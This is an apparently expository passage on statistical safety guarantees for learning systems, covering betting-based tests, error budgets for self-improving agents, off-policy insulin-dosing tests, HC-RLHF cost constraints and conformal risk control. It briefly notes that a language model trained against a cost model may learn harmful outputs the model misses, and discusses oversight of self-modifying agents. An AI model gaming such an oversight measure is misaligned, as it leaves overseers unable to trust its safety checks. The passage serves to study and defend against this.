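Sometimes the user wants to limit the variance itself, for instance to keep a model's predictions from fluctuating too much. *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Bounds for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables* (2025) does this by applying an empirical Bernstein bound directly to the estimated variance. A simple alternative is to bound the average and the average square separately and then combine the two bounds, but this splits δ between them.

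#### Testing by betting

Much of the recent work on tighter bounds treats a test as a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, case by case, that the average harm is below ε. Before each case she chooses a stake λ, and the harm Y in that case multiplies her money by 1 + λ(ε − Y). If the true average harm is ε or more, her expected money never exceeds one unit, however she varies the stakes, so by *Ville's inequality* the chance that her money ever reaches 1/δ units is at most δ. The test passes a solution when her money reaches that level, which is 20 units for δ = 0.05.

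The clean-record rule is the special case where she stakes all her money each time. With a limit of 0.1%, each harmless case multiplies her money by 1/0.999, and she loses it all after a single harm. She reaches 20 units after 2,995 harmless cases. If she stakes only half her money each time, she needs about 5,990 harmless cases, but a harm loses her only half her money, which she can recover with about 1,390 more harmless cases.

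The width of the bound depends on how well she chooses the stakes. According to *STaR-Bets*, earlier methods tried to nearly match the best fixed stake in hindsight, which is the wrong goal when the number of cases is limited. Its own method recalculates the stakes during the test. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) derives its stakes from an idealised experiment with normally distributed data, aiming for a bound that is valid for any sample size and becomes as narrow as the normal approximation for large samples. The paper also reports that, among existing bounds for independent data, Norbert Gaffke's had given the narrowest intervals in practice, but it is not valid when each case may depend on earlier ones. STaR-Bets does best in that setting, although nobody has proved that it always beats other empirical Bernstein methods.

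For the job applicants, better stakes could at most reduce the number of pairs needed from the empirical Bernstein bound's 5,600 to roughly the t-test's 768. That reduction would be useful, but much smaller than the one from replacing Hoeffding's inequality.

### What no test can avoid

Better mathematics cannot remove the term ln(1/δ). Suppose one device never causes harm and another causes harm in 0.1% of uses. After 1,000 uses, the second still has a 37% chance of a clean record. A test that always passes the harmless device must pass every clean record, so it passes the unsafe device at least 37% of the time. Lowering that to 5% takes at least 2,995 uses. The clean-record rule needs no more than that, so it is the best possible for this task.

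*High-probability minimax lower bounds* (2024) turns this kind of argument into a general method. It defines the smallest error that an estimator can stay within, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every population in a class. One way to find a lower limit for this error is to pick two populations that produce similar data but have different correct answers. If the data overlap too much, every estimator gets one of the two wrong with probability above δ.

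For averages, *Information Lower Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation* (2024) shows that an estimator's error must be at least

σ√(exp(ln(1/4δ) / n) − 1),

which is close to σ√(ln(1/4δ) / n) when n is large. In the job-applicant example, an error of 0.1 or less would then need at least 320 pairs at δ = 0.05 and about 2,490 at one in a million. The t-test margin needs about twice as many in each case, so little remains to gain. When n is small compared with ln(1/δ), the required error grows exponentially. A user with ten cases and a δ of one in a million cannot count on the mild logarithmic growth that holds for larger samples.

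Assumptions can reduce the amount of data required by ruling out populations that would otherwise be hard to tell apart. Suppose an engineer assumes that a device either never fails or fails in at least 1% of uses. Then 299 uses without a failure are enough at δ = 0.05, instead of 2,995, because she no longer has to test for failure rates between 0.1% and 1%. But if she is wrong and the device fails in 0.2% of uses, it passes her test 55% of the time, which is eleven times the stated failure probability.

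### Several constraints and repeated training

When a user sets k constraints, each with an allowed failure probability of δ, the probability that the returned solution breaks at least one can be as high as kδ. With five constraints at 0.05, this is 25%. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a user who needs several constraints to hold at once can combine them into one function g, which is 0 if the solution meets all of them and 1 otherwise.

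The learner that tests a single candidate on separate data keeps its total failure probability to at most δ, rather than kδ, without any such change. A candidate that breaks a constraint still has to pass that constraint's test, which happens with probability at most δ. For much the same reason, this learner did not need to halve δ between the two directions. Designers who divide δ by the number of constraints in this setting use more data than they need.

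More constraints do lead to more refusals, though. If a safe candidate passes each of five tests 90% of the time, the learner may refuse it in up to half of all runs.

Each time a model is retrained, the run can return a new unsafe solution. If a university retrains its model every month with δ = 0.05 and independent data, the chance of at least one unsafe solution within a year can reach 46%. If the runs are not independent, it can reach 60%. To keep the yearly chance at or below 5%, the university can give each run a failure probability of 0.05/12. In the job-applicant example, the t-test margin then requires 1,642 pairs per run instead of 768. Splitting the same 5% across 1,000 runs would require only about 3,290 pairs per run, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/δ. However, the university still has to collect a fresh test set for every run.

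#### An unknown number of updates

An equal split requires the user to know the number of runs in advance. Developers of AI agents that modify themselves often do not, since an agent may go on proposing changes indefinitely. *SGM* (2025), short for Statistical Gödel Machine, sets a single error budget for all such changes. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives the k-th test a share that shrinks over time:

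δₖ = δ₀ / (Z k log²(k + 1)).

Here δ₀ is the whole budget, and the constant Z, about 3.4 with natural logarithms, makes the shares add up to δ₀ even over infinitely many tests. With δ₀ = 0.05, the first test gets about 0.031 and the hundredth about 0.000007. For the job applicants, the t-test margin would need about 930 pairs in the first test and about 4,000 in the hundredth. If the evidence for a change is too weak, the agent keeps its current version, which corresponds to a refusal.

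Fresh test data for every update can be hard to get. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes a method for reusing one evaluation set, in which the agent learns only whether each change passed, never its score. Nine yes-or-no answers can form at most 2⁹ = 512 different histories, so an agent that chooses its next proposal from the history alone has at most 512 possible proposals for the tenth round. Over ten rounds there are at most 1,023 possible proposals, and the user can divide δ among them. In the job-applicant example, dividing δ equally would require about 3,300 pairs in total, compared with about 15,800 for ten fresh test sets with δ/10 each. If the agent also saw its scores, there would be far more possible histories and this calculation would no longer work.

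*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) argues that limiting the chance of even one false acceptance makes tests too strict and blocks useful updates. Its method, TRUST, uses a language model to help give promising proposals a larger share of the error budget. Across three benchmarks and two models, TRUST's average gain of 24.84 percentage points was the highest of the methods compared. This is evidence of better performance, but it does not measure how often TRUST accepted a harmful change. A flexible split of the error budget is valid only if the method sets each proposal's share before looking at that proposal's test data.

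If a user can quickly detect and undo an unsafe update, it may be enough to limit the failure probability of each run to δ, which keeps the expected number of failures over k runs to at most kδ. If one unsafe update could do lasting damage, the user needs a stricter limit on the probability of any failure across all k runs.

#### Stopping as soon as the test passes

A user may also collect data gradually and rerun the test after each batch. The t-test and Hoeffding's inequality assume a sample size fixed in advance, but each extra test adds a chance to pass. A line just outside the limit passes a single t-test about 2.5% of the time. With five equally spaced tests, it passes at least once about 7% of the time. If the number of tests is unlimited, its chance of passing at least once approaches 100%.

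The betting test avoids this problem because Ville's inequality covers the whole course of the game, so the user can check after every case and stop as soon as the money reaches 1/δ. Bounds that hold at every sample size are usually wider than bounds for one fixed size. *Information Lower Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation* describes a factor of log(n) as the usual penalty. A user who knows the sample size in advance has no reason to accept that penalty. But when a solution is much safer than the limit, stopping early can save more data than the wider bound adds.

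### The extremes of δ

As δ approaches zero with a fixed amount of data, every margin eventually exceeds the tolerance and the learner refuses everything. How small δ can get before this happens depends on the bound. On the Brazilian grades, with the same assumed spread as before, an empirical Bernstein test could pass a line with no measured gap for any δ down to about 0.00075. The t-test formula would allow a δ of about one in 20 billion, but data on 34,600 students can't justify that much confidence.

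Sampling cannot show that a failure probability is exactly zero. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) discusses this for software that learns to control a system by trial and error. If engineers know the rules by which the system moves from one state to the next, they can try to prove that it never reaches an unsafe state. Without those rules, they would have to check every possible sequence of states to find the exact probability of a violation. Prashant and Easwaran instead sample sequences and calculate lower and upper bounds on that probability, at a confidence level the user sets. They then train the software further on situations that meet the looser bound but not the stricter one, to bring the two bounds closer together.

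At the other extreme, δ = 1 removes the constraint, because every learner meets it. Only the objective f matters, so ordinary least squares becomes acceptable again. Unconstrained maximisation is therefore a special case of the Seldonian problem. But the published regression algorithm does not become least squares at δ = 1, because it still runs its safety test. With the t-test, the margin is then zero, so the learner still rejects any line with a measured gap above ε. The Hoeffding version gives each direction a failure probability of 0.5, which leaves a margin of about 0.07 on the Brazilian grades. It would therefore reject every line at a tolerance of 0.05.

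## Tests against a fallback in insulin dosing and language-model training

When a learner refuses to return a solution, the user carries on with the *fallback*, which is whatever was already in use, such as a doctor's dosing rule or an earlier version of a language model. The fallback has a performance of its own, so refusals have to count in the average. If a new policy passes the safety test with probability q, the expected performance is

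q × new + (1 − q) × old.

Here a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, "old" is the fallback's performance, and "new" is the average performance of the policies that pass.

In an invented example, the old policy scores 100. A cautious learner finds a policy that scores 110 in 30% of runs and keeps the old policy in the rest, so its average is 0.3 × 110 + 0.7 × 100 = 103. An unconstrained learner always returns a new policy, which scores 115 in 80% of runs and 60 in the other 20%, so its average is 104. But if each run sets the treatment of a different person, the unconstrained learner leaves one person in five with 60 instead of 100, while the cautious learner makes nobody worse off.

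Small changes to these numbers would reverse the ranking. If the bad runs scored 54 instead of 60, the unconstrained learner would average 102.8. If the cautious learner had enough data to pass in more than 40% of runs, it would average more than 104. The fallback's quality matters even more. If the old policy scored 60, the cautious learner would average only 75, and every bad result would come from a refusal.

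### Testing a policy on another policy's records

A learner has to test a new policy before anyone uses it, but all the records come from the old one. *Importance sampling* makes this test possible by giving more weight to the records that the new policy would have produced more often than the old one.

Suppose a clinic chooses between two drugs by tossing a coin. Drug A helps 70% of patients and drug B helps 40%. The clinic wants to use its records to estimate the success rate if 90% of patients got drug A and 10% got drug B. It weights each record by the new probability of that drug divided by the old one, so drug A records get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and drug B records get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted success rate is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 67%, which is what the new policy would achieve. This works only if the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one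 might take.

If each record contains a sequence of decisions, the weights multiply. With ten decisions, a record with drug A every time gets a weight of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, and most records contribute almost nothing. As a rough guide, 1,000 such records give as much information as about seven records from the new policy itself. With 20 decisions, they give less than one record would. Hoeffding's inequality depends on the range of the weighted results, so with ten decisions and a result between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.1 at δ = 0.05 would require about 19 million records.

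In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh combine importance sampling with a confidence bound. The user chooses a minimum performance and a failure probability δ, and the learner returns a policy that performs below that minimum with probability at most δ. If the user sets the minimum at the old policy's performance, a new policy counts as unsafe only if it performs worse than the old one. They tested the method on two standard problems and on a digital marketing task with real data. The method cannot limit any harm other than low performance.

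The 2015 paper also describes running the learner repeatedly and gives the total failure probability as at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to kδ for k runs, the same as for the university that retrains every month. He adds that the smaller limit for independent runs had not been proven for this case because the runs share training data.

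### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

A single test on a whole policy either accepts or rejects all of it. SPIBB, the method in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017), can keep the old policy in some situations and change it in others. It counts how often each action appears in the records for each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the old one. SPIBB gives all the remaining probability to the well-documented action with the best estimated result.

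Suppose the old policy chooses among three doses with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the records for this situation show that they were used 12, 10 and 3 times. With a threshold of 10, the new policy still gives the third dose 10% of the time, even if it worked in all three cases, and gives the better of the other two 90% of the time.

SPIBB requires knowledge of the old policy, but it avoids multiplying weights over a sequence of decisions. According to Laroche and colleagues, the data that importance sampling requires can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, whereas SPIBB's guaranteed limit on the loss of performance grows only in proportion to that number. The limit is far too loose to be useful in their own experiments. One experiment had 25 positions on a grid, four possible moves and a planning horizon of about 20 steps. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 with δ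 = 0.05, their formula would require at least 8 million observations of every move in every position. They used thresholds such as 10 and 20 observations. At 20, the theorem allows a loss of more than 100 on a scale from 0 to 1, so only the experiments can show whether the method was safe.

On this grid, the old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues drew a new set of records and trained a new policy 100,000 times, then reported the average score over all runs and over the worst 1%. An ordinary learner improved on the old policy on average but fairly often produced a disastrous one, because some moves appeared in the records only once or twice and the learner relied on those that had looked good by luck. A variant of SPIBB scored above the old policy even in the worst 1% of runs. This variant may use a rarely tried action less often than the old policy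 did, but never more. It has no proof of safety, but it was safer and performed better than the original SPIBB in most experiments.

Another method in the comparison chose the policy with the best worst-case performance and did worse than the ordinary learner. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, without heading for the goal. The high-confidence method of 2015 was nearly safe but improved less than SPIBB. However, Laroche and colleagues tuned each method for its best results, using δ = 0.9 for this one. If that δ has its usual meaning, the method ran with almost no guarantee, so the comparison is a poor guide to its behaviour at δ = 0.05.

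How much the caution helped depended on the old policy. In randomly generated problems with a poor old policy, the ordinary learner was among the best on average and in the worst runs, and SPIBB was too cautious when data were scarce. With a very good old policy, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. Laroche and colleagues also trained a neural network to steer a simulated helicopter. The standard version performed worse than the old policy on average, while the SPIBB version performed better on average and, with a threshold of at least 8, in the worst 10% of runs. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the hard threshold with a gradual one and reports better safety and average performance than SPIBB at a threshold of 10.

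### Insulin doses for simulated patients

In one experiment in the *Science* paper by Thomas and colleagues, performance and harm are separate quantities. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals to keep their blood sugar from rising too high. Too much insulin makes blood sugar fall too low, which can cause confusion, coma or death. The experiment used a computer model of human metabolism that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved as a substitute for animal trials in early testing.

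The dose comes from a formula with two personal settings, CR and CF:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR.

CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and CF is the amount by which one unit lowers blood sugar. The target blood sugar was 108 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). With CR = 10 and CF = 12.5, a person whose blood sugar is 158 mg/dL and who is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate would inject 50/12.5 + 60/10 = 10 units.

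In the main experiment, an imagined doctor proposed a range of 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. The old policy picked a random pair from these ranges each day. Without this variation, the records would contain no information about other settings. The learner could choose among 27 narrower pairs of ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area. Because the old policy picked only once a day, the importance weights did not multiply from meal to meal. The learner in effect averaged over the days whose settings fell inside a candidate's ranges, so 75 days of records gave each candidate about 19 days.

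The *return*, the score to be maximised, penalised every departure from 108 mg/dL and counted departures below it twice as heavily as those above. The constraint used the same penalty but counted only departures below 108. The new policy could not be worse than the old one on this measure of low blood sugar, with δ = 0.05. The learner used t-tests and divided δ among 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the old policy, so each had a failure probability of about 0.0018. To reduce noise in its estimates, it also used predictions from a model of a similar patient. The settings that were best for that model would have caused frequent low blood sugar in the simulated patient being treated, so the model was not useful for choosing a dose.

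Thomas and colleagues compared this learner with one that used the same estimates and the same 27 candidates but had no constraint. It simply returned the candidate with the highest estimated return. They ran each learner 200 times for each amount of data:

| | Constrained learner | Unconstrained learner |
|---|---|---|
| About one month of data | Sometimes changed the policy | Always changed it |
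| About 75 days | Often changed it | Always changed it, with at most about a 5% chance of more low blood sugar |
| About 180 days | Always changed it | Always changed it |
| Runs that increased low blood sugar | None | Often, with small amounts of data |
| Expected return (old policy: −0.1116) | Never below the old policy | Sometimes below it, with small amounts of data |

The unconstrained learner's objective already penalised low blood sugar, but the penalty did not prevent it. The learner picked the candidate with the highest of 27 noisy estimates, and with few days of data that estimate was often high by chance, so the learner sometimes returned a policy that was worse on its own objective. A heavier penalty would have changed what the learner was estimating without making the estimates more reliable.

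The unconstrained learner had become fairly safe for this patient by about 75 days, roughly when the constrained learner began to change the policy often, so the constraint caused little delay. Its main benefit came before then, when the constrained learner mostly kept the old policy. A doctor with a real patient would also not know in advance that 75 days were enough, whereas the test can be applied to each patient separately.

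The small loss in performance depends on the choice of constraint. In the main experiment, the policies that improved the return also tended to reduce low blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues then ran 32 trials with a different constraint, which forbade any increase in the time spent above 180 mg/dL. All 27 candidates either broke this constraint or lowered the return, and the learner returned no new policy in any trial. The constraint thus prevented all of the improvement that had been available in the main experiment.

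Under the original constraint, the time spent with high blood sugar rose slightly, because the experimenters had not required the learner to limit it. But when they started from a different, wider pair of ranges, which caused both high and low blood sugar, the learner reduced both.

Thomas and colleagues repeated the study on all ten simulated adults, with 32 trials for each adult and each constraint, and the failure rate stayed well below 5%. This result is reassuring because a t-test can be too confident when days with very low blood sugar are rare. But it applies to one simulator, and the researchers do not propose the learner for clinical use. A real dosing system would need to account for earlier injections that are still active, and further simulations might include exercise.

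The constraint also makes refusals safe by definition, because it compares the new policy with the old one. Even if a patient's old settings cause frequent low blood sugar, keeping those settings satisfies the constraint. The guarantee limits the probability that a new policy makes the patient worse off, but it does not ensure that the patient is well treated.

### Language models and a learned measure of harm

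Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. A single score for overall preference mixes helpfulness with harm. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, separate the two by training a *reward model* on people's judgements of which response is more helpful and a *cost model* on judgements of which is more harmful.

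The cost model gives each response a number, C. If one response scores c₁ and another c₂, the predicted probability that people find the first more harmful is

1 / (1 + e^−(c₁ − c₂)).

A difference of 2 gives a probability of about 88%. The average cost over future prompts must be at most τ (tau), which is zero in the main experiments. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, also limited the average cost but did not guarantee that the finished model would stay within the limit.

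The new method, HC-RLHF, trains the language model on one part of the prompts and runs a t-test on the rest. During training it uses a pessimistic version of the constraint, which adds a large margin to the estimated average cost:

average cost + 4 × (margin for the current batch) + 2 × (margin for the test set) ≤ τ.

Both margins come from the t-test formula, and Chittepu and colleagues chose the multipliers 4 and 2 by experiment. The training procedure adjusts a penalty weight on cost until the language model meets this stricter limit, so the model is more likely to pass the real test. Because that test is a t-test, HC-RLHF is quasi-Seldonian. The algorithm in the 2025 paper compares the bound on average cost with zero rather than τ, which is correct only when τ is zero.

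#### Results for three small models

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B, which have between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. For LLaMA3.2-3B, they asked GPT-4 to compare responses from HC-RLHF with those from Safe RLHF:

| What GPT-4 judged | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 100 prompts | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness, 100 prompts | 46% | 25% | 29% |
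| Overall, prompts on safety topics | 27.7% | 55.4% | 16.9% |

The helpfulness result is fairly clear. The harmlessness result is weaker, because a split at least as uneven as 46 to 29 would occur about 6% of the time if the two methods were equally good. When both methods gave safe responses, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's as more helpful in 70% of cases for LLaMA3.2-3B and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B. These higher figures are weaker evidence than GPT-4's judgements because the same reward model guided the training.

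To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with δ = 0.1. Every model passed the test, and none was unsafe according to the cost model. If the true failure probability were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would happen about 4% of the time, so the result only barely supports the stated δ. The evidence is weaker still because the training sets were resampled from the same data. Since the test never rejected a model, the runs cannot show how well it catches unsafe ones.

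A further experiment used 72,000 prompts to train LLaMA3.2-3B and 4,000 for the test. The limit on average cost was set at five values, from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12. Safe RLHF can therefore miss a strict limit, but one run per limit is too few to estimate how often either method would.

#### What a bound on the cost score means

The guarantee covers the average score from the cost model, so it covers harm to people only as far as that score measures it. The formula for comparing responses uses only the difference between two costs, so adding 5 to every cost would leave its predictions unchanged. People's comparisons therefore cannot determine which score separates harmful responses from harmless ones. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push harmful responses towards higher costs and harmless ones towards lower costs. Chittepu and colleagues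 left these terms out, which makes a limit of zero hard to interpret. A user would need to compare the scores with human judgements before choosing τ.

A model can also meet a limit on average cost while giving a few seriously harmful responses. If 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which is within the limit. A user who cares most about the worst responses could instead limit the share of responses above some level of harm, using the tests for rare harms described earlier.

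A larger test set does not correct mistakes in the cost model. With 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, the t-test's margin is only about 2% of the standard deviation of the costs, so sampling error is already small. But if the cost model fails to detect some kind of harmful advice, the test will miss it too. Training can make this worse, because a language model trained to get low cost scores may learn to produce the harmful responses that the cost model misses.

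One remedy is to train with the cost model but have people judge the responses in the final test. For a limit of 1% harmful responses and δ = 0.1, 230 responses with none judged harmful would be enough. Judging them takes little work compared with collecting the training data. However, people also make mistakes and disagree about what is harmful, and the guarantee assumes that future prompts resemble those in the test.

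Chittepu and colleagues count a refusal ("no solution found") as safe and suggest that the developer might then return to the base model. But on 85% of prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF less harmful than the LLaMA model before this training, and it judged HC-RLHF more harmful on only 7%. Returning to the earlier model after a refusal could therefore expose users to more harm than releasing the rejected one. A refusal is safe only if the developer withholds both models or has another that meets the limit.

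### Without a safe fallback

A developer can usually postpone the release of a language model, but a system that is already acting, such as a car on a motorway, may have no harmless way to stop. The designer then has to provide a safe alternative in advance or accept that some harm will follow either way. If both the old and the new policy are harmful, a test against a fixed limit may reject a new policy that would halve the harm. A test against the old policy, as in the insulin study, could accept it but would guarantee only an improvement.

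The difficulty is greatest for a system that learns by trying things out in an unfamiliar environment. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, point out that an agent guaranteed to find the best policy must eventually try every sequence of actions, including ones that do permanent damage. They argue that an agent cannot guarantee safety on its own in a completely general environment. Their agent relies on one or more trusted *mentors*, which can be people or other AI systems, to take control when needed.

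The agent treats rewards as low as −L, a large negative number, as possible, although the true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long period of good rewards, it can gain little by trying something new and, as far as it can tell, could lose a great deal. If its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Suppose L is 999 and the agent otherwise expects a reward of 1 at every step. A predicted 0.2% chance of getting −L from then on would bring in the mentor, because 0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 999 is −1.

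The agent also hands over control at random times so that it can learn from the mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that the agent's own policy will not cause an event with a sufficiently simple description unless a mentor has already caused one like it. A mentor only has to know a safe action at each moment, not recognise every dangerous one.

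These results apply to an idealised agent that no computer could run exactly, and mentors would be in control much of the time. In the schedule used for the proof, the chance of a random handover at step t is t^(−1/3), and later handovers last longer. For an agent that looks about 100 steps ahead, random handovers alone would put mentors in control about 70% of the time around step one million and about a quarter of the time around step one billion. The proof also assumes that the mentors are safe, so the design still needs a safe fallback that can take over at any moment.

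## Weaker and stronger forms of safety promise

Under most of the guarantees described so far, the returned solution stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. Some methods need less data because they give a weaker guarantee. Others give a stronger one, but only if the user knows something about the problem that cannot be learned from a sample.

The heating-oil problem that motivated chance-constrained programming is simple enough to compare all the forms of safety promise. A company has to choose its stock of oil before each winter. The harm that solution θ causes in case X is L(θ, X), and the average of that harm over future cases is the *risk*, R(θ). Here θ is the stock and X is the winter's demand. If L is 1 in a winter with a shortage and 0 otherwise, R(θ) is the probability of a shortage. A hat, as in θ̂, marks a solution that a method has chosen from data.

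| Promise | Formula | Assumptions | What a user can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average risk (conformal risk control) | E[R(θ̂)] ≤ α | Past and new cases are exchangeable, and a safer setting never does more harm | If many companies choose their stock this way, at most a share α of them run short next winter |
| Limit on risk with high probability (risk-controlling prediction sets, Learn then Test) | Pr(R(θ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ | Cases come independently from one population | All but a share δ of those companies hold a stock with a risk of at most α |
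| Chance constraint | Pr(L(θ, X) > 0) ≤ p | The user knows the distribution of X | This stock runs short in at most a share p of winters |
| Scenario approach | Pr(R(θ̂) ≤ p) ≥ 1 − δ | Sampled cases are independent and the problem is convex | The stock covers every sampled winter, and all but a share δ of companies run short in at most a share p of future ones |
| Limit on conditional value at risk | Average of L over the worst share β of cases ≤ τ | The user knows the distribution or has plenty of data on bad cases | Even in the worst winters, the average shortfall stays within τ |
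| Worst-case guarantee | L(θ, x) ≤ τ for every x in a stated set | The set contains everything that can happen | No winter in the set causes a shortfall above τ |

### From a known distribution to sampled winters

Suppose demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100,000 barrels and a standard deviation of 10,000. A company that knows this distribution can keep the probability of a shortage at 5% by stocking 116,400 barrels. Its promise needs no δ, because it has nothing to estimate.

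A chance constraint ignores the size of a shortage. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) takes it into account by averaging the harm over the worst share β of cases. In the worst 5% of winters demand averages 120.6, so a company that wants to cover this average has to stock 120.6. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 that a computer can find CVaR without first identifying the worst cases:

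CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / β }.

The language model with 99 responses at a cost of −1 and one at a cost of 50 had an average cost of −0.49. Its worst 5% of responses are the one at 50 and four at −1, which average 9.2. The formula gives the same figure at t = −1, since −1 + (0.01 × 51)/0.05 = 9.2. The model would therefore fail a limit of zero on CVaR, although it meets a limit of zero on the average. A CVaR limit also implies a chance constraint, because harm can exceed τ in at most a share β of cases. But CVaR takes more data to estimate, because with β = 5%, only about 50 cases in 1,000 show how bad the worst cases are.

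A worst-case guarantee is impossible here without a further assumption, because a normal distribution has no largest value. The company would have to declare a maximum demand, say 150, and its promise would hold only if demand never exceeded that number.

A company that does not know the distribution can use the *scenario approach*, which takes demand data from N past winters and chooses the smallest stock that would have covered all of them. The probability that this stock has a risk above p is (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep that probability below δ = 0.05 for p = 5%, the company needs 59 winters. The largest of 59 demands averages about 123, so the company typically holds a reserve of 23 above the mean, 40% more than the 16.4 it would need if it knew the distribution.

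Marco Campi and Simone Garatti extended this result in 2008 to *convex* problems, in which any blend of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. If the solution consists of d adjustable numbers, N has to satisfy

Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of N. The table of allowed misses for the tumour classifier comes from the same calculation, with d − 1 as the number of misses. A plan with eleven adjustable numbers (d = 11) therefore needs about 16,960 cases for p = 0.1% and δ = 0.05.

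The scenario approach uses the same cases to choose the solution and to guarantee it, which a Seldonian learner must not do. The scenario approach can do this because at most d of the cases determine the solution of a convex problem. Removing any of the others would not change the solution, so they serve as a test. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the formula does not apply to it.

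Prashant and Easwaran's method is of this kind. They judge whole sequences of states instead of single states because some limits, such as a limit on a vehicle's average speed, make sense only over a period of time. Their bounds hold "with δ confidence", so their δ corresponds to 1 − δ here.

### Conformal calibration on ten winters

Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, limits the average risk. It requires *exchangeable* cases, meaning that every ordering of the past and new cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one population meet this condition.

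Suppose the company has records of ten winters, with demands of 84, 91, 94, 97, 99, 102, 104, 108, 113 and 121, and accepts an average risk of α = 0.2. It proceeds as follows:

1. For each possible stock, count the past winters that would have ended in a shortage. A stock of 121 gives none, 113 gives one and 108 gives two.
2. Add one imaginary winter that always ends in a shortage, to stand for the winter to come. The adjusted rates are 1/11, 2/11 and 3/11, or 9%, 18% and 27%.
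3. Choose the smallest stock with an adjusted rate of at most 20%, which is 113.

The imaginary winter is the *finite-sample correction*. Without it, the company would choose 108, because that stock would have run short in two of the ten past winters, which is exactly 20%. But the ten past demands divide the scale into eleven gaps, and the next winter's demand is equally likely to fall into each. Three of the gaps lie above 108, so a stock of 108 would have a 27% chance of running short. Only two lie above 113, which lowers the chance to 18%.

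For harms other than a simple yes or no, let B be the largest possible harm in one case. The condition then becomes

(total harm in n past cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With a limit of 5%, ten winters would be too few, because even a record with no failures gives a bound of 1/11, or 9%. The method would fall back on its safest setting, which has to meet the limit in every case. Nineteen winters are enough, whereas the scenario approach needs 59 for δ = 0.05. The company also holds less oil than under the scenario approach, because the largest of 19 demands averages 118.4.

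The saving comes from the weaker promise. If many companies each used their own 19 winters, 38% of them would hold a stock with a risk above 5%, and nearly 5% would hold one with a risk above 15%. The other companies' risks would be low enough to bring the average down to 5%. With a lot more data, the risks would cluster around 5%, though roughly half could still be above it.

### Limits that hold for most calibrations

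A company that cares about its own stock, not the average over all companies, needs a limit that holds with probability 1 − δ. *Risk-controlling prediction sets* provides one by computing an upper confidence bound on the risk of each setting. The method starts with the safest setting and moves towards riskier ones until the bound exceeds α. It need not divide δ among the settings, because the risk can only rise as it moves. It returns an unsafe setting only if the bound fails at the point where the true risk crosses α, which happens with probability at most δ.

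Some harms do not fall steadily as a system's settings become stricter. Suppose a filter removes doubtful claims from a chatbot's answers, and the harm is the share of the remaining claims that are false. If one of four claims is false and a stricter setting removes a true one, this share rises from 25% to 33%. *Learn then Test* handles such cases by testing each setting separately and correcting for the number of tests, much as the 2017 insulin learner divided δ among its candidates.

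With ten winters, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, neither method would accept even a stock of 121. A stock with a 20% risk has a 10.7% chance of getting through ten winters without a shortage, just above δ. One more winter without a shortage would be enough.

A Seldonian learner makes the same kind of promise, with g(θ) = R(θ) − α. The main differences are that it also trains the solution and that it can limit a different range of harms. For example, conformal risk control cannot directly calibrate the gap between two groups' average errors, because that gap is not an average of harms to individuals. Limiting the average of d over many runs would not help either, because d would average zero for a learner that favoured men by 0.28 grade points in half of its runs and women by 0.28 in the other half.

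### Converting between the promises

If the harm in each case lies between 0 and 1, a user can convert a high-probability limit into a limit on average risk. At most a share δ of runs break the limit, and their risk cannot exceed 1, so

E[R] ≤ (1 − δ)α + δ ≤ α + δ.

This is the same sum that gave the patient's worst-case risk of 5.1% in the tumour example.

The opposite conversion uses *Markov's inequality*. If a quantity is never negative and averages at most α, it reaches α/δ with probability at most δ:

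Pr(R ≥ α/δ) ≤ δ.

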